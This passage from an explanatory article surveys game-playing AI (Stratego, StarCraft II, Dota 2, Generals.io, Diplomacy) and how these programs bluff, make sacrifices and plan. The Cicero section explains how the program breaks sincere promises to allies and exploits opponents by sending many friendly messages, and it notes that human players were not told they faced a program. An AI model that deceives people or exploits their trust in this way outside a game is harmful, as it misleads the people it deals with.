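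Most of these replies were meant to work against any opponent. Libratus also computed some on the riskier assumption that opponents would keep using the same bet size, and it used those only if opponents did so most of the time. Both kinds respond to bets that opponents already favour, and neither involves losing chips in one hand to change how people will play in a later one.

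## Hidden pieces and information in Stratego

In Stratego, a piece's identity can stay hidden for hundreds of moves, while a poker hand hides two cards for only a few rounds of betting. A Stratego player who gives something up to keep a secret or learn one may therefore benefit much later in the same game.

### What a capture gives away

Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both and remove the lower-ranked one, or both if the ranks are equal. The ranks run from the 10 (the Marshal) down to the 2 (the Scout). The Spy ranks below them all but can defeat the Marshal, though only by attacking it. Bombs and the Flag cannot move, and a Bomb defeats every attacker except a Miner (a 3). A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving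 the opponent with no legal move.

Capturing with a hidden piece therefore reveals its rank to the opponent. If a hidden 9 takes a 6, the opponent loses the 6 but learns where the 9 is. The opponent can then chase it with the 10 and keep the 7s and 8s away from it. Each side has only one 9, so the opponent also learns that none of the other hidden pieces is a 9.

Movement also reveals information. A piece that has moved is neither a Bomb nor the Flag. Only a Scout can cross several squares at once, so a Scout posing as a strong piece has to move one square at a time. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ataraxos receives this kind of evidence. For each piece, the network's input records which revealed ranks that piece has threatened, which it has fled from, and which it has stood beside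 without attacking.

### How DeepNash learned

DeepNash learned to set up its pieces and choose its moves through self-play. It uses no search and picks each move from its policy, after filtering out some very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes.

Simple self-play has the same cycling problem here as in poker, described earlier. Counterfactual regret minimisation avoids it by averaging strategies. DeepNash's training method, *Regularised Nash Dynamics*, instead changes the rewards so that the current strategies converge. The method repeats three steps.

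The first step adjusts each player's reward by comparing the current policy π with a fixed reference policy π_ref:

r′ = r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(π(b)/π_ref(b)).

Here r is the ordinary reward, a is the player's own action, b is the opponent's, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose η = 0.2 and the reference chooses a move 50% of the time. A player who chooses that move 90% of the time loses 0.12 of reward when choosing it, while a player who chooses it 10% of the time gains 0.32 when choosing it. The last term gives each player whatever the other loses through the adjustment, which keeps the game zero-sum.

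In the second step, both players adapt to the modified game until their strategies stop changing. Each action's probability rises or falls in proportion to how much better or worse the action does than the player's average. In the third step, the resulting strategies become the new reference, and the process starts again.

A coin-guessing game illustrates the effect. One player hides a coin in the left or right hand, the other guesses which, and the loser pays half a point. In equilibrium both choose each hand half the time. Suppose the first reference has the hider choosing left only 10% of the time. With η = 0.2, the strategies settle as follows:

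| Round | Hider chooses left | Guesser guesses left |
|---|---|---|
| First reference | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 31% |
| 2 | 56% | 45% |
| 3 | 53% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 51% |

The adjustment pulls the round 1 strategies towards a poor reference, so they are not yet an equilibrium. Each move of the reference removes more of the error. In Stratego, a neural network can only approximate the second step, and the game is too large for anyone to compute exactly how exploitable the result is.

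The reward comes from winning or losing and has no term for information. Training therefore reinforces protecting a hidden 9 only if doing so leads to more wins.

### Material traded for information

In one of several positions that DeepNash's developers published from its games against people, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, while its opponent still had every piece ranked 7 or higher. But DeepNash had located five of those seven pieces (the 10, the 9, an 8 and two 7s) and had kept its own most important pieces hidden. It estimated the position's value at 0.403 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is about a 70% chance of winning if a draw counts as half a win ((1 + 0.403)/2). DeepNash won the game.

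A player who knows where the enemy 10 is can keep valuable pieces away from it and bring up the Spy. The player's hidden 9 can attack a known 8 or 7 without risking a Bomb or the 10. The opponent has more material but must guess which piece it is attacking each time.

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's announcement of DeepNash, says that the program "sacrificed" the 7 and the 8 and located the enemy pieces as a result. Their research paper more cautiously says only that DeepNash lost them. The position supports the cautious version. A high value estimate after the losses means that the network does not simply count pieces, but DeepNash may have lost some of its pieces in attacks that it expected to win. Value estimates from before each battle would help to show whether DeepNash traded pieces for information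 or recovered from failed attacks. If the estimate held steady whether or not the attacked piece turned out to be stronger, the information was probably worth about as much as the piece.

In another position, DeepNash could have taken a 6 with its hidden 9 but made a different move. Its developers think keeping the 9 hidden was probably worth more than taking the 6. This makes sense under the rules, but the capture might also have put the 9 on a bad square. One could test the explanation by giving the network the same position with the 9 revealed. If secrecy was the reason, the policy should then assign a much higher probability to taking the 6.

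### Positive and negative bluffs

The developers call it a *positive bluff* when a player makes a piece look stronger than it is, and a *negative bluff* when a player makes it look weaker. A negative bluff resembles slow-playing in poker.

In Perolat and colleagues' example of a positive bluff, DeepNash chased an opponent's known 8 with a hidden Scout. Only a 9 or a 10 outranks an 8, and DeepNash had already lost its 9, so if the chase was genuine, the pursuer had to be the 10. The human player led it towards an ambush by the Spy, which attacked and lost to the Scout.

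DeepNash risked one of its eight Scouts and removed the only piece that could attack its 10 and survive the battle. The 10 could then move more safely for the rest of the game, so the bluff's benefit lasted much longer than the chase. Attacking with the Spy was not necessarily a mistake by the opponent. Suppose, for illustration, that the opponent values capturing the 10 four times as much as keeping the Spy. The attack is then worthwhile on average if the chance that the pursuer is the 10 is more than one in five. As with a poker bluff, the Scout's chase works because a real 10 would sometimes do the same.

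In the negative bluff, DeepNash moved its hidden 10, and the opponent took it for a weaker piece and attacked it. Calling this a bluff relies heavily on the opponent's reaction. DeepNash may have moved the 10 for some ordinary purpose, and an opponent who expected bluffs may have misread the move.

The developers chose these positions themselves and inferred the reasons for DeepNash's play from its moves. They also caution readers about words such as "deception". The examples show that DeepNash's play can mislead experienced people, but not how often similar attempts lose the piece.

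### How strong DeepNash's opponents were

DeepNash's 42 wins in 50 ranked games on the Gravon website are the main evidence that its style works against people. Sokota and colleagues raise several objections to this test. Most players had left Gravon by April 2022, and the site's final ranking for that year lists only 25 players. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

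Although Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, other results support their criticism. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on DeepNash, expected it to do very well if it could enter the human world championships. At a demonstration during the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. That is still a good record against enthusiasts, but a bluff that worked on Gravon might have failed against the best players.

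### How Ataraxos trains and searches

Ataraxos also learns by self-play with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, but its reference never changes. The reference policy picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. The penalty's weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 during training. Sokota and colleagues found that lowering such penalties too quickly brought rapid early gains but left a less varied policy that was often easy to exploit. Predictable play is a disadvantage in Stratego because opponents infer a piece's rank from its movements.

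When Ataraxos learns which moves were good, it uses λ = 0.5, which means it looks ahead only about two of the player's own moves on average before relying on the value estimate. If giving up a 7 to find the enemy 10 helps win the game 300 moves later, training can reinforce the exchange directly only if the estimate rises soon after the battle. Training games ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, compared with 200 in the matches against people. The stricter limit produced better play, perhaps because it discouraged wasted moves.

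Ataraxos searches before each move. A separate *belief network*, trained on games between copies of the final policy, predicts the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. Ataraxos draws a set of possible arrangements from the belief network and plays out 1,000 continuations, trying each legal move at least once for every arrangement. Each continuation lasts 40 plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The move network chooses the moves for both sides after the first and estimates the value of the final position. Ataraxos averages these estimates to give each candidate move a score q.

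The scores then adjust the policy:

π_new(a) ∝ [e^q(a) · ρ(a)^α · π(a)^β]^(1/(α + β)).

Here π is the network's policy, ρ is the random reference policy, α is 0.002 and β is 0.02. Suppose the network gives one move a 60% probability and another 10%, the reference policy gives them equal probabilities, and the search scores the second move 0.05 higher. After the update, the second move is nearly twice as likely as the first. Ataraxos picks its move at random from the new probabilities, so it remains somewhat unpredictable even after searching.

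This search can find useful bluffs. In the simulated continuations, the network plays the opponent's side with only the information the opponent would have, so the opponent may retreat from a Scout as it would from a 10. But the simulated opponent does not adapt if Ataraxos starts bluffing more often. The search stays close to the trained policy, which limits how far it can exploit this failure to adapt.

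### Results against Niemeijer and the effect of search

In July 2025, Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer under more demanding conditions than DeepNash faced on Gravon, and finished with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win. At the world championship soon afterwards, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

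The training run cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimated that DeepNash's cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based on a DeepNash researcher's recollection that training took two to three months. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

The programs differ in their networks and training as well as in search, so Ataraxos's better results do not measure what search adds. Tests of Ataraxos with different settings are more useful for that. The table gives its Elo rating. On the Elo scale, a lead of 123 points predicts a score of about 67%.

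| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Network without search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search to 10 plies | 2189 | 2165–2215 |
| Search to 40 plies, as used against Niemeijer | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| 40 plies, with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| 40 plies, with no penalty for leaving the network's policy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

Search clearly helps, but most of the gain appears at 10 plies, and the intervals for 10 and 40 plies overlap. Even 40 plies is a small part of most games. The games against Niemeijer lasted from 165 to 1,420 moves, so any plan for the distant endgame had to come from the network's value estimates. Without the penalty for departing from the network's policy, search made Ataraxos much weaker than it was with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents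 do not share.

People have played against AI in series of 50 games at Barrage, a shorter variant of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Sokota and colleagues say that good play in Barrage requires more bluffing and more sandbagging (hiding a piece's strength).

| Version | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | Axel Hangg, ranked fourth in the world | 29 | 17 | 4 |
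| Without search | Sébastien Crot, ranked third | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Without search | Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| With search | Pim Niemeijer | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Counting draws as half, Ataraxos scored 55% against Niemeijer without search and 67% with it. If the games were independent, the standard error of that difference is about 9 percentage points, so the difference could be due to luck. But by the second series Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same set-ups and a similar style, which should have helped him. The results without search are more informative about bluffing. The network beat three of the four highest-ranked players in a variant where concealment matters more, so a trained policy can handle concealment at that level without looking through possible continuations.

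### How often the programs bluff

Neither team has published a count of its program's bluffs. Players told Sokota and colleagues that Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do, and uses others that people consider too risky. They also found its pieces unusually hard to identify and said it seemed lucky, with opponents making moves that helped it. A strong program that mixes its moves well might give that impression, but so might any opponent who wins 15 of 20 games.

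The closest published figure to a bluffing frequency is for how Ataraxos sets up its pieces. It surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two thirds of the time, so an opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs cannot be sure that the Flag is behind it. This helps conceal the Flag, but it is not a bluff with a moving piece.

The code for Ataraxos and the records of its 20 games against Niemeijer are public, so researchers could count bluffs in which a weak hidden piece chases a stronger revealed one. They would also need to count how often a hidden piece chases a revealed piece it could beat, because whether a chase is believable depends on the proportion of bluffs to real threats.

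## Long-run strategy and fast execution in StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide parts of the map, as Stratego hides the ranks of opposing pieces, but they are played in real time rather than in turns. A program can therefore win by acting faster and more precisely than people, even if its long-term decisions are no better.

### Macro and micro

Players call the long-run side of these games *macro*, which includes gathering resources, building bases, developing technology and choosing when to fight. *Micro* is the second-to-second control of units, such as pulling a wounded soldier out of a battle.

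Many macro decisions in StarCraft have a delayed payoff. A new base for the Terrans, one of the game's three races, costs 400 minerals, as much as eight marines (basic soldiers). A player who builds one has a smaller army for a while and a larger one later, provided the opponent doesn't attack in between. Technology involves similar delays. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Hydralisk, a unit of the Zerg race that is strong against the flying Mutalisk. Before training Hydralisks, a player needs a Hydralisk Den, which requires an upgraded base called a Lair.

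Good micro can make up for a smaller army. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of ranged combat, an army's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit and to the square of the number of units. Ten units can therefore match twelve if better control makes each of them 44% more effective (12²/10² = 1.44). The result of a battle therefore does not show whether the winner had invested better or controlled its units better.

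Examining what a program built also does not fully separate strategy from execution. A program with excellent micro can defend a new base with fewer soldiers, so it can safely invest earlier than a person could. Its economy may then seem to result from foresight when it depends partly on fast execution.

### How AlphaStar trained

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded human games, according to Han and colleagues. The network received both the current situation and summary statistics of the strategy in a human game, such as the order in which the player built structures. This is called *conditioning*. Given different statistics, the same network could play a different opening, so training could keep trying many human strategies instead of only the one that was winning most at the time.

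Reinforcement learning then improved the network in a *league* of agents, which helps to prevent the cycling that simple self-play can produce, as in poker and Stratego. AlphaStar's league had three *main agents*, one for each race, each with one *main exploiter* and two *league exploiters*. Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league.

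An exploiter does not need to be a good all-round player. Suppose a main agent always builds a second base early and leaves it undefended. An exploiter can learn to attack at that moment and nothing else. The main agent will keep losing until it learns to scout, defend the base or build it later. The league therefore pushes agents to invest only when they can survive the period of weakness that follows.

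AlphaStar chose its actions without search, as *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes, so any preparation for a later army had to come from the trained network.

### The matches and the dispute over speed

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each, according to Packt Hub. It lost a live game to MaNa in January 2019.

| Test | Conditions for AlphaStar | Result |
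|---|---|---|
| TLO, December 2018 | Wider view of the map than a human player's | 5–0 |
| MaNa, December 2018 | Wider view of the map than a human player's | 5–0 |
| MaNa, January 2019 | View limited as on a human player's screen | 0–1 |
| Online ladder, 2019 | Limited view and stricter limits on actions | Grandmaster with all three races |

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* says the live loss shows the importance of the wider view. But it was only one game, and Smithsonian Magazine notes that MaNa's five earlier defeats were against a previous version of the program. The change of view, other differences between the versions, or chance may have caused the loss.

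Critics also objected to AlphaStar's speed and precision. DeepMind replied that the program averaged about 280 actions a minute against the two professionals, fewer than they did, but conceded that its actions might be more precise. Scientific American gives more than 300 a minute as a typical professional rate. But a whole-game average is a poor measure of speed in battle, because a program can act slowly for ten minutes and very quickly in the few seconds when the armies meet. Human players also make many redundant clicks, which raise their average without affecting the game.

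For the online matches, DeepMind restricted AlphaStar to a camera view like a human player's and, with TLO's help, tightened the limits on how often it could act. According to DeepMind (2019), AlphaStar then played on the official server, on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players. Vinyals and colleagues report that it reached Grandmaster level with each race and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. This result is better evidence of general skill than the December matches because AlphaStar faced many opponents under tighter limits.

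Even with these limits, AlphaStar's control exceeded human level in some respects. Han and colleagues calculate from the published figures that it averaged 259 actions a minute when playing Zerg but peaked at 1,192, or about 20 a second. Without redundant actions, the peak was 823 a minute, or about 14 a second. Short bursts at that rate could decide a battle, so AlphaStar's rank shows that it was a very strong player, but not that its long-run strategy was equally strong.

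### Human games or reward

AlphaStar may not have discovered the value of investing in a later army on its own. Its training started from the games of human players, who had already worked out when to build bases and develop technology. The penalties and rewards described earlier also kept it close to human play during training.

Imitation alone can produce workable investments. *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) trained a network on 2,005 recorded games of the original StarCraft to predict what a skilled player would build next, with no reward for winning. Its top prediction matched the player's choice 45.4% of the time. When the network controlled production in an existing program, the program won 68% of games against the built-in Terran opponent.

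That opponent was weak by human standards, and imitation alone did not take AlphaStar to the top either. *AI and Wargaming* puts the purely imitative agent at Gold, the third-lowest of StarCraft II's seven leagues, and says that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster only when training started from human demonstrations. The Gold figure may describe an early version, since the same account gives the length of the training league as 14 days, while Han and colleagues say the final version trained for 44. Either way, reinforcement learning added a great deal, but a higher rating could come from better timing of investments, better micro or both.

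Han and colleagues' attempt to reproduce AlphaStar suggests that human knowledge was especially important for preserving slow strategies during training. They started with a network trained to imitate human games and built a small version of the league, which generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early Zerg attacks, although the human games included much longer plans. An agent may stop exploring slow strategies once a fast one works against its current opponents, even though the reward for winning does not penalise slow strategies.

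To widen the range of strategies, Han and colleagues trained separate imitation agents on groups of human games that featured particular units or plans, and used these agents as starting points for new exploiters. They also guided the main agent with rules about the game, such as which buildings a unit requires. Their program, TStarBot-X, beat two Grandmaster players 7–0 and 4–1. Because they changed several things at once and had far less computing power than DeepMind, their results don't show how AlphaStar would have developed without human games. But the results make it doubtful that reward alone produced AlphaStar's range of investments. More likely, human games supplied most of the openings, and reinforcement learning selected among them and improved their timing and execution.

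### OpenAI Five against professionals

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without imitating human games. Two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a building in the opposing base, and players use gold to buy items that make their heroes stronger. Berner and colleagues list these games against professional teams and well-known players:

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost | Length of games in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
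| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 | 17, 49, 39 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| August 2018 | Chinese Legends | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 | 49, 48, 32 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 | 17, 32, 28 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 | 38, 21 |

The August defeats were all long games. Berner and colleagues explain that early versions tended to take large group fights rather than gather resources for later. They could win in under 20 minutes but had trouble recovering if they fell behind. Later versions gave more resources to their strongest heroes and avoided fights when behind. The two long wins against Team Lithium are consistent with that improvement, although differences between the opponents and changes to the game make the comparison imprecise. Short wins can also be misleading,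 since human teams sometimes surrendered early.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games if the 3,140 that human players abandoned are counted as wins, and about 99.0% if they are excluded. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

Hand-written rules made some of OpenAI Five's long-run decisions. They set the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, so the network did not decide whether to save gold for an expensive item. The buying rules varied during training, partly based on human data, to prepare the network for different items. The network itself learned where to move, when to gather resources and when to fight.

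A separate program chose the AI team's heroes. It estimated the chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams from a pool of 17 heroes. The full game had 117 heroes, so the professionals faced an unfamiliar selection. In the first game against OG, the AI team's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first choice. These are the program's own estimates, but they suggest that the AI team began the game with an advantage.

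OpenAI Five also had advantages in execution. It reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, while a person typically takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. It received all the available information at every step, whereas people had to click around the map to find some of it.

### Giving up heroes and territory

When OpenAI announced its Dota 2 program in June 2018, it noted that the agents repeatedly gave up their own safe lane, where a team can most easily collect gold, to take control of the enemy's. This resembles a positional sacrifice. Professional teams already made the same trade, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement how often it helped.

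The program learned to make this trade without imitating professional games, but its reward influenced where heroes went. Berner and colleagues list a penalty for each second a hero spent in the wrong lane, and they acknowledge that shaped reward probably affected the program's style of play.

OpenAI's account of the final agent describes it risking heroes more than deliberately sacrificing them. People often retreat when a hero has little health left, while OpenAI Five seemed good at judging when an attack with such a hero was worth the risk. It also used up items and powerful abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

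As with DeepNash's lost pieces, an agent's estimate of its chances can help distinguish a sacrifice from a mistake. About five minutes into the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimate fell when it unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. By that measure the deaths were setbacks, even though it went on to win. OpenAI published the replays, so researchers could look for lost heroes and towers that did not lower the estimate.

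### Predicting attacks from the network's memory

When OpenAI Five attacks a tower, it may have prepared the attack in advance or may just be hitting the nearest target. Raiman and colleagues tried to tell these apart by using *probes*, the small networks mentioned earlier, to predict from OpenAI Five's memory which enemy buildings a hero would help destroy.

Each probe was trained to output a number that rose towards 1 as the event approached. This target was multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each 0.133-second step before the event, so it was 0.78 for an attack 30 seconds away, 0.47 for one 90 seconds away and 0.08 for one five minutes away. For events beyond the end of a training segment, the probes learned from their own predictions, like the predictor of the winner described earlier.

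Raiman and colleagues then used 4,000 games to choose the thresholds above which a prediction counted as "yes", and tested the probes on another 1,000. They report detecting plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead (in the abstract they write "minutes"), but their chart of lead times uses the earliest correct prediction of each event, so it leaves out false alarms and does not require the prediction to stay correct until the attack.

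The paper plots the probes' recall (the share of actual events they predicted) and F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms. It discusses how these scores changed during training but does not state their values. Scores for the agent's own team levelled off after about 10,000 versions of the network, while those for enemy attacks kept improving until version 56,000.

The games against OG provide clearer examples. In the first game, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. One would expect a plan to change this way, but a good forecast of the battle would too.

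Probes can also use OpenAI Five's memory to help predict what the opponent will destroy, even though that memory cannot contain the opponent's private plan. The information that makes this possible, such as the positions and health of the heroes, may also explain some of the predictions about its own team. Researchers could compare these results with those of a probe that receives the visible game state without the memory. If the memory allowed much better predictions of the agent's own attacks, the case for planning would be stronger. Researchers could also alter the memory and see whether the heroes changed their target.

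### Generals.io and reward for winning alone

Generals.io, a simpler real-time game, provides a clearer test of whether self-play can learn long-run strategy without human games or shaped reward. Two players spread armies across a grid and can see only the area around their own territory. A player wins by capturing the enemy's base, called the general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent whose only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It played both sides, with no league of earlier opponents.

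In the game, players lose 40 to 50 soldiers when they take a neutral castle, which then produces one soldier every two turns. The castle takes 80 to 100 turns to replace the lost soldiers, and until then the player has fewer for attack or defence. Training games lasted about 730 turns on average, so a castle taken early could replace those soldiers many times over.

Training used no discounting and set λ to 0.9, which corresponds to about ten turns of actual play on average. A castle takes much longer than that to make up for the resources spent on it, so the value estimate has to reflect the advantage of owning one before the extra soldiers arrive.

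A randomly initialised agent almost never found the enemy general at the normal distance. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals two to six steps apart and moved them further apart in five stages. The agent advanced to the next stage when it won at least 60% of test games against random play. This curriculum contained no strategic advice, but it let the agent learn to finish short games before it had to learn long ones.

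The final agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. Over two months on the public ladder it won 946 of 1,147 games and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. Against the two highest-rated humans, it won 189–67 and 32–18. The first result is overwhelming evidence that the agent was the stronger player, but an equally strong player would do at least as well as the second about 3% of the time by luck.

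Execution matters less here than in StarCraft because each player can make only one move every half-second, which rules out bursts of 20 actions a second like AlphaStar's. The agent still has some advantage, because it chooses a move in about 32 milliseconds and can respond on nearly every turn without tiring or misclicking. But the limit makes it more likely that much of its success comes from deciding where to send armies.

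An earlier Generals.io agent learned from human games and then from self-play with shaped reward. Its developers found that self-play without shaping led to an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Straka and colleagues' agent shows that this doesn't always happen, at least in a game of this size. Shaping sped up learning in their smaller comparison. After 24 hours, agents with extra reward for larger armies and territory led by about 150 Elo points on average, but after 48 hours the lead had fallen to about 90, and two of the four pairs of runs were level.

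Straka and colleagues show much less about how the agent plays. They describe castles as investments and explain how a player can pretend to attack on one side before attacking on another, but they do not report how often their agent invests in castles or feints this way. Their main analysis of the network's internals concerns the location of the enemy general. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, one part of the network focused on the correct three-by-three area in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This suggests that the network represents where the general is likely to be, although they caution that it does not establish how the agent uses the information.

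The ladder games are public, so researchers could count how often the agent expands to a new base, measure how long it stays weaker afterwards, and check whether it waits for a safe moment to expand.

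## Alliances and broken promises in Cicero's Diplomacy games

Diplomacy players can see the whole board, unlike players of StarCraft and Dota, but they can't see the promises others make in private or the moves others are about to make. A player may leave an ally's territory alone for most of the game and seize it near the end. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, sometimes cooperates with a player and later attacks them. Whether the earlier cooperation was part of a long plan depends on how Cicero chooses its moves.

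### The game and its scoring

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on a map with 34 *supply centres*. Controlling more centres lets a player build more armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each game year has two movement turns. Before each one, players negotiate privately in pairs, but no rule obliges them to keep their agreements. Everyone then submits orders simultaneously. Opposing units of equal strength usually block each other, so players need other players' units to support their moves.

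Cicero's league games lasted at most eight game years, or 16 movement turns. If nobody had won by then, each player's score was the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. If the players hold 8, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 0 centres before the last turn, a player with 8 is on course to score 64/214, or 30%. Taking one centre from the other player with 8 raises that to 81/216, or 37.5%, and the victim has no turn left to retaliate.

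### How Cicero plans a turn

Suppose Cicero is playing France, and England wants to move a fleet from the North Sea into Belgium. Cicero first predicts what every player will do, using a network trained to imitate people. The network takes the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations as input, and assigns a probability to each set of orders.

A network trained only to imitate human players is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the network predicted with 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network now predicted Belgium with 85% probability, since such thanks usually follow a real agreement in human games.

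Cicero therefore corrects the predictions by planning. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain, it assumes that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − w · D(πᵢ‖τᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the player's expected final score given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is the imitation network's prediction. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)), which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. As the weight w increases, the predicted player behaves more like a typical human and less like one who only maximizes expected score.

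Cicero calculates the expected score by working out the position after one turn of orders, then estimating that position's value over the rest of the game. It learned to make this estimate through self-play, with a similar penalty for departing from human play. The penalty matters because self-play without human data can produce habits that human allies do not share. Meta had earlier built a program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several human players, even without messages.

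Cicero then chooses its own orders by picking the set a with the highest value of u(a) + w log τ(a), where w is 0.003. When predicting other players, it draws w from a range of 0.001 to 0.3, before some adjustments. It therefore allows for opponents who stick closely to typical human play, while giving itself more freedom to depart from such play.

Suppose Cicero's best orders include supporting England's fleet into Belgium. Cicero passes these orders to a language model, together with the orders it is trying to get England to give. Bakhtin and colleagues call the two sets of orders an *intent*. The language model might then write to England, "I'll support you into Belgium."

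Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. A group of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense and rejected about 53% of messages in the league games. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's intended orders seem less likely, and it rejected about 19%. A third estimates how each message would change the recipient's moves. If the choice of message affects Cicero's expected score enough, this filter discards the worst three of eight candidates.

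Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it submits the orders from its latest plan, then starts again on the next turn.

### How a sincere promise gets broken

When Cicero, playing France, promises to support England's fleet into Belgium, the promise is sincere if its intended orders include that support when it sends the message. Cicero may still change its plan before the deadline, perhaps because Germany offers something better. If it keeps the promise, England's fleet enters Belgium. On the next turn, Cicero may be able to take Belgium for itself.

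By then, Cicero's friendly messages to England affect its choice only through the imitation network, which takes the conversation as input and gives friendly orders a higher probability. Suppose the network gives 60% to orders that keep the peace and 2% to an attack on Belgium. The attack's disadvantage is then 0.003 × ln(0.60/0.02), or about 0.01, so Cicero attacks if that raises its expected final score by more than about one percentage point. In the earlier scoring example, taking a centre from an ally on the last turn was worth more than seven percentage points.

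Cicero's promises about later turns are based on even less planning. It plans only its orders for the current turn. To save time, it uses a network that imitates human players to fill in the later orders in an intent. If Cicero tells England that it will help against Germany next year, it is describing what a person in its position might do. It does not store the promise as a commitment, and next year's planning may lead to different orders.

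A ten-turn alliance can result from ten separate decisions in which cooperation looked best at the time. Cicero can still leave an ally alone because its value estimate accounts for gains much later in the game, just as AlphaZero can sacrifice a pawn. But a long alliance followed by an attack does not show that Cicero intended the attack from the start.

### How lost trust affects its plans

Cicero can respond once a betrayed player retaliates or refuses to cooperate. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, proposes a truce to England. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and moves its own forces away. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast.

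The network that Cicero uses to estimate values receives the current and previous positions and the recent orders, but no messages. Because its training stays close to human play, it can learn that attacking a neighbour tends to provoke retaliation. But it cannot distinguish an attack that breaks a promise from an attack by a player who promised nothing. If people lose trust after a broken promise and retaliate more fiercely, the estimate cannot include that extra retaliation.

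Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model their effect on relationships over the rest of the game.

### Results in the online league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Negotiations lasted five minutes per turn. The other players did not know that Cicero was a program until Meta told them after the research had ended.

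Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while an equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%. Its six opponents in each game split the remaining 74.2%, an average of 12.4% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The person ahead of it averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

These results show that Cicero was a strong player, but they do not measure how well it formed alliances. Brown and colleagues counted the times one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these per game, compared with 3.5 for the human players. The orders it had planned before talking to anyone that turn would have produced 2.1, so talking improved its coordination, though not to the human level.

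In simulations, how much messages helped Cicero depended heavily on its opponents. Against six programs that imitated human players, it scored 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without. Sending about four times as many messages raised its score against these programs to 50.4%, but hardly helped against six copies of Cicero. Brown and colleagues explain that the imitation programs had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly behaviour, which made them easy to exploit.

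### The dispute over honesty

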